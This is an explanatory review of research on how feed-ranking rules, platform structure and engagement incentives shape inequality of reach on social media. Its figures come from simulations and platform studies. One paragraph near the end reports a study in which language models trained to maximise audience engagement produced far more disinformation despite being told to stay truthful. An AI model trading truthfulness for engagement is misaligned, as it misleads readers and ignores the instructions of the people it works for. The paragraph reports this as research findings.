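Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility*, compared six ranking rules in a simulation of 1,000 users over 30 days. Each time a user is active, they have a 30% chance of publishing a post, a 50% chance of commenting on one and a 20% chance of reacting to one. Comments count as posts and can also appear in feeds. A feed holds 12 posts from the previous 36 hours, and the user picks one at random to respond to. All posts therefore have the same appeal, so none of the inequality in the results comes from differences in appeal.

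Three of the rules choose from everybody's posts. One puts the newest first, and another puts those with the most engagement first. The third, collaborative filtering, recommends posts liked by the people whose past likes overlap most with the viewer's.

The other three favour followed accounts. Two of them reserve up to 60% of the slots for those accounts and sort by either time or popularity. The last adds up weighted scores for several signals, including how new a post is and whether the viewer follows its author.

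| Rule | Gini coefficient, posts | Posts shown at least once | Gini coefficient, creators | Creators shown at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody's posts, newest first | 0.68 | 38.5% | 0.32 | 99.6% |
| Everybody's posts, most popular first | 0.99 | 1.8% | 0.85 | 29.2% |
| Collaborative filtering | 0.20 | 99.4% | 0.26 | 100% |
| Followed accounts favoured, newest first | 0.57 | 93.1% | 0.37 | 100% |
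| Followed accounts favoured, most popular first | 0.84 | 74.3% | 0.73 | 100% |
| Weighted mix of signals | 0.46 | 97.6% | 0.43 | 100% |

The Gini coefficients measure inequality in impressions and include posts and creators that got none.

Even the feed of everybody's newest posts never showed most posts, because newer ones pushed them out of the 12 slots before anyone looked. It showed 76% of posts with 24 slots and 20% with six.

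Popularity ranking showed fewer than one post in 50. The correlation between a post's early popularity and its later exposure reached 0.98 within two hours of publication. Since users responded at random, the posts that led early did so by chance.

Collaborative filtering gave almost the same result as filling the slots at random would. For every 100 times a user is active, users open 70 feeds with 840 slots in total and add 80 posts or comments, an average of 10.5 impressions per post. If each impression went to a random post, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.17, close to the 0.20 in the table. When likes are random, the likes of "similar" users contain no information about taste. Morini and colleagues note that other studies have found collaborative filtering favours popular items when it learns from records in which popularity is already unequal. The 0.20 is therefore a poor forecast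 for a real platform.

### What following adds

Favouring followed accounts gets many more posts shown, because a post competes in many small pools instead of one large one. Favouring these accounts raised the share of posts shown from 1.8% to 74.3% under popularity ranking.

Ranking by popularity also gives well-connected creators an advantage when the feed favours followed accounts. In such feeds, switching from newest first to most popular first increased the reach of the best-connected 5% of creators by as much as 40% of all users, while less-connected creators generally lost reach. Posts by creators with many followers are considered for more users' feeds, so they have more chances to collect the early engagement that popularity ranking rewards. When the feed ranked everybody's posts by popularity, well-connected creators had no such advantage.

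This difference mattered more as the simulation ran longer. When everybody's posts competed on popularity, different creators got lucky over time, so the share of creators who had ever appeared in a feed rose from 29% after 30 days to 67% after 90. The Gini coefficient for creators fell from 0.85 to 0.64. When the feed favoured followed accounts, the coefficient stayed at about 0.71 because the same well-connected creators kept their advantage. By the end, ranking by popularity had produced less inequality between creators, even though it shared attention less equally among individual posts.

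The size of the platform changes the comparison as well:

| Posts shown at least once | 1,000 users | 5,000 users | 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody's posts, newest first | 38.5% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Everybody's posts, most popular first | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Collaborative filtering | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Followed accounts favoured, newest first | 93.1% | 92.3% | 88.9% |
| Followed accounts favoured, most popular first | 74.3% | 36.8% | 21.0% |
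| Weighted mix of signals | 97.6% | 98.8% | 98.7% |

With 10,000 users, showing everybody's newest posts first gave a Gini coefficient of 0.97 for posts, almost as high as the coefficient under popularity ranking. A post's reach then depended on whether anyone opened the app in the moments before newer posts replaced it.

Favouring followed accounts also did less to counteract popularity ranking on the larger platforms. However, the researchers increased the average number of connections per user from about 20 to 198 as the platform grew, which made each user's pool of followed accounts much larger. People on a real platform may not follow ten times as many accounts when it has ten times as many users, so the difference between small and large platforms could be smaller.

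### Four platform structures

Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026), in *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, simulated 10,000 accounts on four kinds of platform. Users of the Reddit-like platform see posts from groups they have joined. The Twitter-like platform connects users to accounts they follow, and the Facebook-like platform combines friends, groups and pages. On the TikTok-like platform, anyone's posts can reach every user.

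Each feed holds ten posts, sorted either by time or by number of reshares. Every post has a quality between −1 and 1, and users reshare a post only if its quality exceeds their personal minimum.

| Platform | Posts anyone saw, newest first | Posts anyone saw, most reshared first | Average quality seen, newest first | Average quality seen, most reshared first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit-like | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
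| Facebook-like | 8.8% | 5.0% | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Twitter-like | 7.5% | 3.5% | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| TikTok-like | 16.9% | 0.2% | 0.38 | 0.03 |

Each run produced about 4,460 posts, so the 0.2% on the TikTok-like platform was about nine posts, and each feed had room for ten. Nearly everyone saw the same few posts, which were among the first published. Among posts that anyone saw, a typical one had about ten viewers in the chronological version and 4,600 in the popularity version.

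The quality of these winners was random. Across ten runs with identical settings, the average quality of what users saw ranged from −0.24 to 0.44 under popularity ranking. Under chronological ranking, the highest and lowest averages were 0.08 apart.

On the Facebook-like and Twitter-like platforms, popularity ranking reduced the number of posts people saw but modestly improved their quality. Posts there spread through chains of people who reshared only what met their standards, so several people had already judged a post by the time it had many reshares.

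The result for the simulated Reddit-like platform is weak evidence about Reddit. The platform had only 2,000 links between its 10,000 users and 100 groups, so at least 8,000 users belonged to no group. The feed had so little to show most people that it could hardly have made a difference. The experiment and audit described earlier both found that rank affects attention on the real r/popular feed.

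The runs were also short, since the average user was active only once in each. On the TikTok-like platform, the first popular posts kept their places for the rest of the run, whereas Morini and colleagues removed every post after 36 hours.

### What both simulations leave out

Neither simulation includes a model that learns what each viewer is likely to enjoy. In Morini and colleagues' simulation, users respond at random, so they have no tastes to learn. In Saeed and colleagues' simulation, users differ in how much quality they demand, but a post's reshare count is the same for all of them.

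In the threshold model, differences in predicted taste limited how much one post could gain from a small advantage. The TikTok-like platform lacks those differences, so it is more like a page of trending posts than TikTok's For You page. Its 0.2% figure is therefore closer to a worst case than to an estimate.

Both simulations also leave out the position effect, which would probably add to the inequality under any rule that gives everyone the same order.

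### Measurements on Twitter and X

The top 1% of Twitter users got almost 80% of all impressions and almost 90% of quote tweets, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the 2022 analysis by Lazovich and colleagues. Lazovich and colleagues identified recommended posts from strangers as a possible source of the inequality. But their figures describe Twitter's ranked timeline, so they do not show how much of the inequality a chronological feed would have produced.

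*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison using data from another team, which had recorded both the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 Americans at the same time in February 2023. Most participants leaned left, so Efstratiou and colleagues matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones.

| | Chronological feeds | Ranked feeds |
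|---|---|---|
| Centralization | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Different accounts shown | 22,900 | 11,800 |
| Pairs of a participant and an account they saw | 31,900 | 17,700 |
| Participants who saw Elon Musk's account | 94 | 179 |
| Participants who saw the next most widely seen account | 74 | 68 |

Centralization runs from 0 to 1 and rises as exposure concentrates on a single account. It was nearly twice as high in the ranked feeds as in the chronological ones, largely because of Musk, who had bought Twitter a few months earlier. Nearly half the participants saw his account in their ranked feeds, compared with a quarter in their chronological feeds. The second most widely seen account reached slightly fewer people in the ranked feeds than in the chronological ones.

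The number of different accounts also fell by almost half, but partly because each participant saw fewer of them, on average about 85 in the chronological feed and 47 in the ranked one. The average account's reach rose only slightly, from 1.4 participants in the chronological feeds to 1.5 in the ranked ones.

Even without Musk, the ranked feeds were more concentrated than the chronological ones. The other nine accounts in each feed's top ten made up 1.3% of all participant–account pairs in the chronological feeds and 2.4% in the ranked ones. The accounts in the top ten also changed. The Associated Press, the *New York Times* and *The Onion* lost much of their reach in the ranked feeds, while several influencers gained.

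The comparison covers about two weeks at an unusual moment for one company. An account owned by the head of the platform is also a poor guide to how ranking treats other accounts. A far larger earlier experiment assigned about 2 million Twitter users to a chronological feed, but Efstratiou and colleagues describe its results in terms of which politicians and news sources gained, not overall inequality.

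Posts from strangers are harder to study because a chronological feed of followed accounts has none for comparison. For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) set up 120 automated accounts on X during the 2024 US presidential election. The average Gini coefficient for these accounts' exposure to users they did not follow was just over 0.45. Earlier research had found 0.6 to 0.7 for exposure to friends' tweets.

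Ye and colleagues regard the two levels as similar, but their figure is lower, so it is not evidence that recommending strangers concentrates attention more. Their figure is also not comparable to the coefficients above 0.95 that Lazovich and colleagues reported for all of Twitter, because an audit counts only the accounts that appear in its own feeds and leaves out the many that nobody sees.

Comparing ranked and chronological feeds on X may be harder in future. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) cites a November 2025 report that X now ranks its Following feed too, so researchers can no longer assume that feed is chronological.

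### Political video on TikTok and YouTube

Views are spread more unevenly across an account's videos on TikTok than on YouTube. Kevin Munger, Benjamin Guinaudeau and Fabio Votta studied nearly 2 million political videos from 11,546 accounts and found the 64-fold gap mentioned earlier between a TikTok account's most viewed video and its median one. On YouTube the gap was 40-fold, according to Penn State's *TikTok lowers barriers to virality, keeps tight control through algorithm*.

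The YouTube figure comes from only 33 leading political channels. Large channels have subscribers who watch many of their videos, which raises the typical view count and makes the ratio smaller. A comparison with small YouTube channels might give a different result. The number of videos per account matters too, since an account that posts more often has more chances of an exceptional hit.

The ratio also doesn't show whether attention is more unequal between accounts on TikTok. Munger said TikTok is better at giving every post some audience, even when its author has few followers. TikTok could therefore have more inequality within accounts and less between them.

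### More variety for each viewer, less overall

Personalization can widen each viewer's choices while concentrating attention overall. Suppose four people each watch ten videos from a single creator, and no two watch the same creator. One of them watches creator A. A recommender then leads each of the other three to switch four of their ten views to A. Those three people now watch two creators instead of one, but A's share of all views has risen from 25% to 55%.

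The reverse is also possible. If all four people start by dividing their views equally between A and B, and personalization then moves each of them to a different single creator, each person watches one creator instead of two, but the number of creators with an audience rises from two to four.

Fleder and Hosanagar (2008), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, showed how the first pattern can arise in a shop. Suppose 70% of a group of similar customers would choose product A without any recommendations, and 30% would choose B. The shop recommends whichever has sold more to that group, and customers accept the recommendation half the time. If A is ahead, its long-run share is

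0.5 × 70% + 50% = 85%

If B gets ahead early, its share is

0.5 × 30% + 50% = 65%

That is enough to keep B ahead, although most customers would have chosen A. This happens 27% of the time, by Fleder and Hosanagar's formula.

They then simulated 50 customers with different tastes and 50 products. Each customer knew about only a few of the products. A recommendation made a customer aware of a product and temporarily more likely to choose it. One recommender suggested whatever was most popular among similar customers. Another did the same but ranked products lower if they were popular among all customers.

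| | Gini coefficient of sales | Products the average customer knew | Different products the average customer bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0.72 | 5.98 | 1.67 |
| Popular with similar customers | 0.81 | 6.33 | 1.47 |
| Same, with general popularity discounted | 0.74 | 6.79 | 1.83 |

With the second recommender, customers bought a wider range of products, but sales still became slightly more concentrated. Customers were discovering products that were new to them but already popular with others.

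The choice of baseline could reverse the conclusion. When Fleder and Hosanagar gave customers a list of the five best-selling products instead, the Gini coefficient was 0.85. Both recommenders therefore concentrated sales more than having no recommendations did, but less than the best-seller list did.

The effect also depended on how persuasive the recommendations were. When they only made customers aware that a product existed, the first recommender raised the Gini coefficient by 1.4% and the second lowered it by 1.4%. A feed probably has more influence than that, since viewers rarely see the posts it leaves out. But the simulated shop had a fixed set of products that people could buy repeatedly, whereas a feed constantly receives new posts.

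Viewers' own choices can also change the outcome. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023), Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West simulated 600 users and 600 items on five political topics, from far left to far right. The topics at either end appealed strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The system recommended items that similar users had consumed.

When simulated users picked recommendations at random, they saw more and more content from the two extremes. For those who started with a far-right item, far-right content rose from about 13% to 17% of recommendations over 20 steps. When users chose according to their tastes, they consumed less extreme content on average than if they had chosen from the whole catalogue. They usually passed over niche items, and the system learned to show fewer of them.

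Horta Ribeiro and colleagues attribute this to how niche the content was, not to its politics, and think content about Japanese carpentry might fare the same way. An audit whose automated accounts accept every recommendation could therefore overstate how much attention real people give niche content. The simulation tracked topics rather than individual posts, so it doesn't measure how unequal the posts' reach would be.

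### When ranking spreads attention

A ranking can concentrate attention without using popularity. *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, a 2014 experiment, showed people the same stories in several orders and measured how unequally they distributed their votes. A random order produced the least inequality, and that inequality reflected only differences in appeal. An order based on recent activity produced slightly more. Ranking by popularity produced much more, and so did a fixed order that ignored votes. The popularity ranking had almost stopped changing after the first 50 people voted, so later participants saw an effectively fixed list.

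Attention is therefore most concentrated when everyone sees the same order and that order rarely changes. Personalization reduces concentration by showing people different orders, provided that the system can detect real differences in taste. Letting posts expire also reduces it, because the order changes more often.

The effect of ranking also depends on how unevenly connections are distributed among accounts. In *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks*, a 2026 simulation, feeds that sorted posts by quality were among the most unequal when all accounts had the same number of connections. When a few accounts had most of the connections, the same feeds were among the least unequal, because a good post from a little-known account could rank above a worse one from a famous account.

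Replacing a chronological feed with a personalized one could therefore increase inequality between posts while reducing it between accounts. Testing this on a real platform would require impression counts under both feeds for every post and account, including the ones nobody saw.

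## What kinds of appeal are amplified, and how do creators respond?

People may engage with a post without being glad they saw it. Platforms record engagement, so feeds amplify whatever gets it, and a title that draws a few extra clicks counts as an improvement even if it misleads people.

Suppose a cook can post the same recipe video under a plain title or a misleading one. Of the people who see the plain title, 5% click, and 60% of those are glad they did. With the misleading title, 5.5% click, but only 40% of those are glad. For every 1,000 people who see the post, 30 are glad they clicked if the title is plain, and 22 if it is misleading.

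If the elasticity of reach with respect to clicks is 10, the misleading title reaches 2.6 times as many people as the plain one. Of 100,000 people who see one title or the other, about 72,000 see the misleading one. Roughly 2,420 of the 100,000 end up satisfied, compared with 2,600 if the audience were split equally and 3,000 if everyone saw the plain title.

When the discussion site LessWrong installed a commercial recommendation engine, the click-through rate was 20–30% higher in a randomly chosen test group than in the control group, a developer reports in *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW*. The engine had achieved this by recommending the most clickbait-like posts. Votes did not solve the problem, because readers seemed to vote on those posts at least as much as on others. The team then required half of the recommended posts to be more than a year old.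 This lowered the click-through rate, but the developer thought it was obviously the right choice.

### Anger on Twitter in 2023

The 806 pairs of Twitter feeds that Efstratiou and colleagues used to measure concentration came from a randomized experiment on what the ranking favoured. The experiment collected the first ten tweets from each participant's ranked feed and the first ten from their chronological feed of followed accounts. Participants then saw both sets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

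| Share of political tweets | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing anger | 52% | 62% |
| Hostile to the author's political opponents | 38% | 46% |
| From the reader's own political side | 48% | 50% |
| From the other side | 11% | 16% |

Angry political tweets got about 1.5 times the exposure of other political tweets, relative to how often each kind appeared in the chronological feeds. This advantage is modest compared with the hundredfold gaps between individual posts. Anger can improve a post's chances, but it doesn't explain why one angry post becomes a hit and another does not.

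Participants slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. The ranked tweets also made them feel worse about the other political side.

The researchers then reordered each participant's roughly 20 tweets, starting with the ones the participant said they wanted. The reordered feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side did not. Ranking by stated preference could therefore reduce anger but also show people fewer opposing views. With so few tweets to choose from, the researchers could not tell whether a larger pool would have supplied civil tweets from opponents.

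### What X's feed has favoured since

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment in the summer of 2023, reported in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds.

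| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Likes on the median post | 40 | 933 |

The ranking favoured entertainment as well as political activism, and news organizations lost more than half of their share. The ranked feed selects posts that people like and also shows those posts to more people who can like them, so the difference in likes does not measure a difference in appeal.

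A study of feeds from September and October 2024 examined a possible reason for the gap between engagement and what people want. According to *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026), Ziv Epstein and colleagues asked 715 American users of X about values such as tolerance and dominance, and compared their answers with the posts in their feeds. Posts from followed accounts tended to match users' values. The ranking was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with those values, a result that Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) also describes.

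Replies seem to account for much of the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but often replied to argue. Replies made up 6.8% of interactions, but X weights them heavily in the engagement score. If all the other interactions were likes, replies would supply 66% of the points under the 2023 weights and 42% under the August 2026 weights. X may have used different weights in autumn 2024. The study was also observational, so it cannot establish that replies caused the mismatch.

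A feed can let users rank posts by their own values instead of by engagement. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports experiments with 141 and 250 people in which participants set how much weight each value had in their own ranking. The resulting feeds matched their values and differed substantially from the engagement-ranked ones.

Findings about X also go out of date quickly. *Twitter Thoughts For You*, a commentary from July 2026, reports that after a change to the ranking, followed accounts supplied 37% of the first 300 posts in one user's feed, up from 27%. It also criticizes having to treat each like as training data and withhold likes from posts one doesn't want more of. Withholding likes this way makes engagement a worse guide to what people enjoyed.

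### Reddit's ranking code

For news, researchers have estimated how much engagement a platform would lose by ranking for something else. Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, studied Reddit's main politics community, where users share and discuss news articles. Reddit published its code until 2017, so Moehring could reconstruct the ranking formula. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, it was:

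score = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) − age in seconds ÷ 45,000

A post needed ten times as many net votes to make up for being 12.5 hours older. A post with 1,100 net votes ranked above a post of the same age with 1,000, by a margin equal to being about 31 minutes newer.

Moehring measured the position effect by comparing Reddit posts that had different ranks but nearly equal scores, and so were probably similar in appeal. Moving from second place to first raised new comments by 43.6%, and moving up a place further down the page had a smaller effect. Reddit adds noise to the vote counts it displays, so Moehring excluded pairs whose scores were within 0.05 of each other, equivalent to a 12% difference in votes. Because the remaining pairs were close but not tied, the comparison relies on a model to estimate the effect at an exact tie.

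Moehring next estimated which articles each user would comment on if the feed were ranked to maximize that user's comments. People who usually commented on articles from credible publishers would continue to do so, while those who favoured less credible publishers would see and comment on even more articles from those publishers. A personalized feed can therefore increase or reduce the reach of reliable articles, depending on the audience.

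Ranking instead to maximize engagement with credible publishers would have reduced total comments by 5.0%. A compromise would have reduced them by 2.0% and raised credible publishers' share of the average user's engagement by 6.8 percentage points. These figures come from a model of commenting and don't directly measure how much people read or how long they stay.

The effect of alternative rankings on engagement also seems to vary by platform. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes a six-month experiment in which 9,386 people used a browser extension that either left their feeds unchanged or applied one of five alternative rankings. The alternatives reduced active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X.

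Researchers who compared news posts on several platforms found that a user's posts linking to lower-quality news got more engagement, on average, than the same user's posts linking to higher-quality news. This held even where no algorithm ranked the posts. A feed that ranks by engagement would therefore magnify a difference that exists without ranking.

### When extreme views attract more likes

Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for engagement*, show how such a preference can arise from who presses the buttons. They extend the model behind the experiment with cat and dog pictures. Each news item takes a position on some question, such as the benefits of a vaccine, and the positions are centred on the truth. Readers' own views are centred there too. The platform ranks items by popularity:

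popularity = clicks + η × (likes and shares)

Here η is the weight of a like or share relative to a click. Readers cannot tell how extreme an item is until they click on it. They like or share it only if its position is close to their own view, and readers with extreme views do so more readily.

The table uses the simplest form of the model's assumptions to compare an item at the truth with one that differs from the truth by 1.5 standard deviations of readers' views.

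| | Item at the truth | Extreme item | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and shares per 100 clicks | 1.5 | 8.2 | 5.5 |
| Popularity per 100 clicks, η = 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Popularity per 100 clicks, η = 20 | 130 | 264 | 2.0 |
| Popularity per 100 clicks, η = 100 | 249 | 920 | 3.7 |

More popular items rank higher and then attract clicks from everyone, including people who would never share them. In the paper's simulations, raising the ranking weight η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between what people read and the truth from 2.4 to 3.6. The gap between what the two political sides read grew from 1.8 to 2.8. Total engagement also rose, which gives the platform a reason to choose a high weight.

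This trade-off depends on extreme readers being quicker to like and share. If all readers were equally quick, the item that matches the truth would get about 2.8 times as many likes and shares per click as the extreme one, because more readers hold views near the truth. Weighting likes heavily would then favour accuracy.

Germano and colleagues support their assumption with evidence from Facebook, where extreme articles were about four times as likely as others to be shared at least 100 times. But they note that sharing clusters at the political extremes only for subjects such as national news and politics, not for sport, entertainment or travel. The model is therefore a poor guide to non-political content such as recipe videos.

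### What a steeper reward is worth

Creators who know what a feed rewards have a reason to supply it. A simple contest shows how much they might spend. Suppose each post's share of the audience is

share = effort^k ÷ Σ effort^k

where the sum covers all the competing posts and k sets how steeply the reward rises with effort. For a post with a small share, k is the elasticity of reach with respect to effort.

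If 100 creators make the same effort and the whole audience is worth $100,000, each earns $1,000. The table shows what happens if one of them puts in 10% more effort and the others do not respond.

| k | That creator's new earnings | Gain from 10% more effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1,048 | $48 |
| 1 | $1,099 | $99 |
| 5 | $1,601 | $601 |
| 10 | $2,553 | $1,553 |
| 50 | $54,249 | $53,249 |

With a k of 10, it would be worth paying up to $1,553 for an improvement that most viewers might hardly notice. But if all 100 creators made the same improvement, each would be back at $1,000, minus the cost of the improvement.

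When n identical creators compete for an audience worth V, each keeps spending until another dollar of effort brings in only a dollar. If effort is measured in dollars, that happens at

effort = k × V × (n − 1) ÷ n²

Two creators competing for $1,000 would each spend $125 when k is 0.5, $250 when it is 1 and $500 when it is 2. They split the audience equally in all three cases, but when k is 2 they spend everything they earn. With 100 creators, this happens when k is only slightly above 1. If k is any higher, they cannot all keep spending the same amount without losing money, so some have to stop or post only occasionally.

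Luck weakens the link between the effort put into a post and its reach. If extra effort has little effect on a post's chances, a creator may do better to publish more posts than to work harder on each one.

All effort counts the same in the contest, whereas a real creator chooses between improving a video and improving how it looks in the feed. YouTube, for example, lets creators test up to three thumbnails, the still images that advertise a video, on different viewers, and has since extended the tool to titles. If thumbnails typically differ in performance by 6%, the best of three will be about 5% better than one picked at random, which is as large as post B's advantage over post A. YouTube picks the winner by watch time, which gives misleading images less of an advantage than clicks would, since disappointed viewers can leave.

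### Do creators change what they make?

David Clementson, a communication researcher, argues that these incentives affect more than the posts at the top of a feed. In his commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (2026), he describes ranking as a selection environment that rewards some messages and shows people what spreads, which gradually changes the supply of posts available to everyone. A short experiment could therefore find that a ranked feed had no effect on its viewers' beliefs even if ranking had changed what people post. A chronological feed would not protect anyone from that change, because it draws on the same supply.

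There is good evidence that some kinds of post earn more engagement than others. An analysis of millions of posts found that members of the US Congress get far more engagement for partisan attacks than for posts about their legislative accomplishments, as reported in *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* (Petrova, 2026). The extra engagement gives politicians a motive to attack, but this finding does not show that they attack more as a result.

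Engagement can affect whether people post again and what they post. Moehring cites experiments in which users who received comments on their posts were more likely to post again. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), William Brady and colleagues followed 7,331 Twitter users and found that those whose outrage won likes and retweets became more likely to express outrage later. Two experiments with a total of 240 people also suggested that the feedback caused this change. Both parts of the study concerned feedback from other users, so they support the idea that people learn from engagement but do not show what ranking adds.

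Selection can also work without any creator changing style, if ranking helps some accounts gain followers. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more likely to follow conservative activists. At the end of the study, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one kept following the accounts they already followed. An account can therefore keep reaching the followers it gained through recommendations after the recommendations stop.

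The supply of news is harder to reconcile with a strong version of Clementson's argument. In the comparison of several platforms, higher-quality news was much more common than lower-quality news and received far more total engagement, though less per post. That balance would be surprising if publishers cared only about engagement per post. Reputation, professional standards and income from outside the feed may all limit how far publishers adapt to it.

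AI models can make the adaptation much faster. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained language models to write text to win over a simulated audience. For social media posts, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. At an elasticity of 10, a 7.5% advantage would double a post's reach. The 188.6% is a relative increase, so it does not mean that most of the posts were false. Real readers might also respond differently from simulated ones.

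### The case for ranking by engagement

Engagement is an imperfect but informative guide to what people value. Participants in the 2023 Twitter experiment slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 82% of the chronological users who switched to the ranked feed used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The difference may reflect enjoyment or habit. Switching the ranked feed off had no clear effect on use.

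Asking people what they want is difficult because few users answer surveys, while a platform collects engagement data from everyone who opens the app. LessWrong limited what its recommendation engine could recommend, kept using it, and made an even mix of recommended and recent posts the default for logged-in users.

Ranking by engagement can also help unknown creators, since recommendations let their posts reach people who do not follow them, though their chance of a large audience may still be small. The ranked feeds that Gauthier and colleagues recorded included some posts that were not already very popular, as a quarter had 174 likes or fewer. In the chronological feeds, half of the posts had 40 likes or fewer.

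## What would make reach less unequal, and at what cost?

People who want feeds to spread reach more evenly may have different aims. Some want fairness to creators, so that equally appealing posts get similar audiences. Others want the feed to find good posts it would otherwise miss. Still others want viewers to get more out of their time.

Making good posts easier to discover can also make reach more unequal. If a platform lowers the pass mark of its first test, a good post that would have failed may go on to reach hundreds of thousands of people, which widens the gap between it and the many posts that still fail.

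Each aim also needs its own measurement. A platform can check fairness by comparing impressions with appeal, and value to viewers by recording watch time or asking people. For discovery, Su and colleagues count the posts that pass a set threshold of positive responses within a week or three months of being tried out. Counts at a low threshold show how well little-known posts are doing, and counts at a high threshold show whether more posts are becoming hits.

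### Random variation in rank

Randomness weakens selection by giving some slots to posts that narrowly miss the threshold. In the softmax model, a higher temperature means more randomness. If all viewers respond alike and scores are logarithms of appeal, the elasticity of reach with respect to appeal is 1 divided by the temperature.

The table applies this to posts A and B, which have like rates of 4.0% and 4.2%, when they divide 202,000 viewers between them.

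| Temperature | B's reach relative to A's | A's reach | B's reach | Average like rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0106 | 100 | 2,000 | 200,000 | 4.198% |
| 0.0212 | 10 | 18,400 | 183,600 | 4.182% |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 55,300 | 146,700 | 4.145% |
| 1 | 1.05 | 98,500 | 103,500 | 4.102% |

Doubling the temperature halves the elasticity, which reduces the ratio of B's reach to A's to its square root. If B had a hundred times A's reach, it now has ten times. A's reach rises ninefold and B loses 8% of its audience, but the total number of likes falls by only 0.4%.

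Randomness lowers the average like rate only a little here because viewers like A almost as much as B. It lowers the rate more when it gives slots to posts they like much less. Suppose the pool also contains a post with a like rate of 2.0%. At the three lower temperatures, that post would get practically no slots. At a temperature of 1, it would get nearly half as many as B, and the average like rate would drop to 3.7%, 12% below its level in the top row. Shuffling only posts with nearly equal scores avoids most of that drop.

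### When random order increases inequality

Bower, Lum and colleagues at Twitter found in *Random Isn't Always Fair* (2022) that complete shuffling can make reach more unequal. They trace the problem to candidate pools, because a creator who appears in many viewers' pools has many chances to win a random draw.

Their example has ten viewers and ten creators. Each viewer's pool contains four creators, and the viewer sees only the one at the top.

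| Creators | Pools each one appears in | Impressions each, ranked by relevance | Expected impressions each, random order | Expected impressions each, weighted draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.01 |
| Three | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 to 1.12 |
| Six | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.91 to 0.99 |

Ranking by relevance puts each creator first in exactly one pool, whereas shuffling gives the creator who is in every pool a one in four chance with each of the ten viewers, or 2.5 viewers on average. Platforms may make real pools this lopsided by topping up small ones with popular posts, even if those posts suit the viewer less well.

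Bower and colleagues also simulated 2,000 users, each with a pool of 40 items drawn from 1,000. Ten of the less relevant items were much more likely than the rest to enter a pool. When the items in each pool were ranked randomly, the top 1% of items got more than 20% of all views.

Their remedy gives more weight in the draw to items that appear in fewer pools. The last column of the table uses the simplest version, which sets a creator's weight to 1 divided by the number of pools they appear in. In the larger simulation, the method cut the top 1%'s share of views to as little as 2%, while randomization that ignored the pools could not get it below 6%. Perfect equality is usually impossible because a creator who appears in only one pool can get at most one impression.

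### More trial impressions for new posts

Extra trial impressions address mistakes in staged testing, most of which happen in the first and smallest test. They may also change how hard creators work. Nguyen describes a loop in which newcomers put in little effort because they expect too little early exposure to make it worthwhile. The platform then treats their weak results as a sign of low quality and tests newcomers even less.

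In a one-month experiment at Google, Wang and colleagues found that reserving a slot for new content increased uploads and had only a minor effect on viewers' short-term engagement. This suggests that more exposure can encourage creators. An ordinary experiment, which divides only the viewers, cannot measure the effect on uploads because both groups draw on the same posts. Google therefore divided the posts as well, so that, for example, 5% of viewers would explore 5% of the posts.

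X's allowance for small accounts is much more limited. According to Mick, it covers original posts from accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers, and only for a post's first two hours or 200 views. That gives newcomers a chance, but 200 views are too few to tell which of two similar posts is more appealing.

### Removing small creators' videos

How much viewers lose when a feed gives small accounts more exposure depends on what they would have watched instead. Hu, Huang and Zhang, in *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, analyse two experiments on a large short-video platform in Asia. They define small creators as those with fewer than 1,000 followers, about 99% of the platform's creators.

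In December 2022, the platform removed a random half of small creators' videos from the candidate pools of 4.5 million viewers. Another 9.1 million viewers kept their full pools. Over the 11-day experiment, removing the videos raised watch time by 0.33%, or about 19 seconds a day for someone who watches 95 minutes a day.

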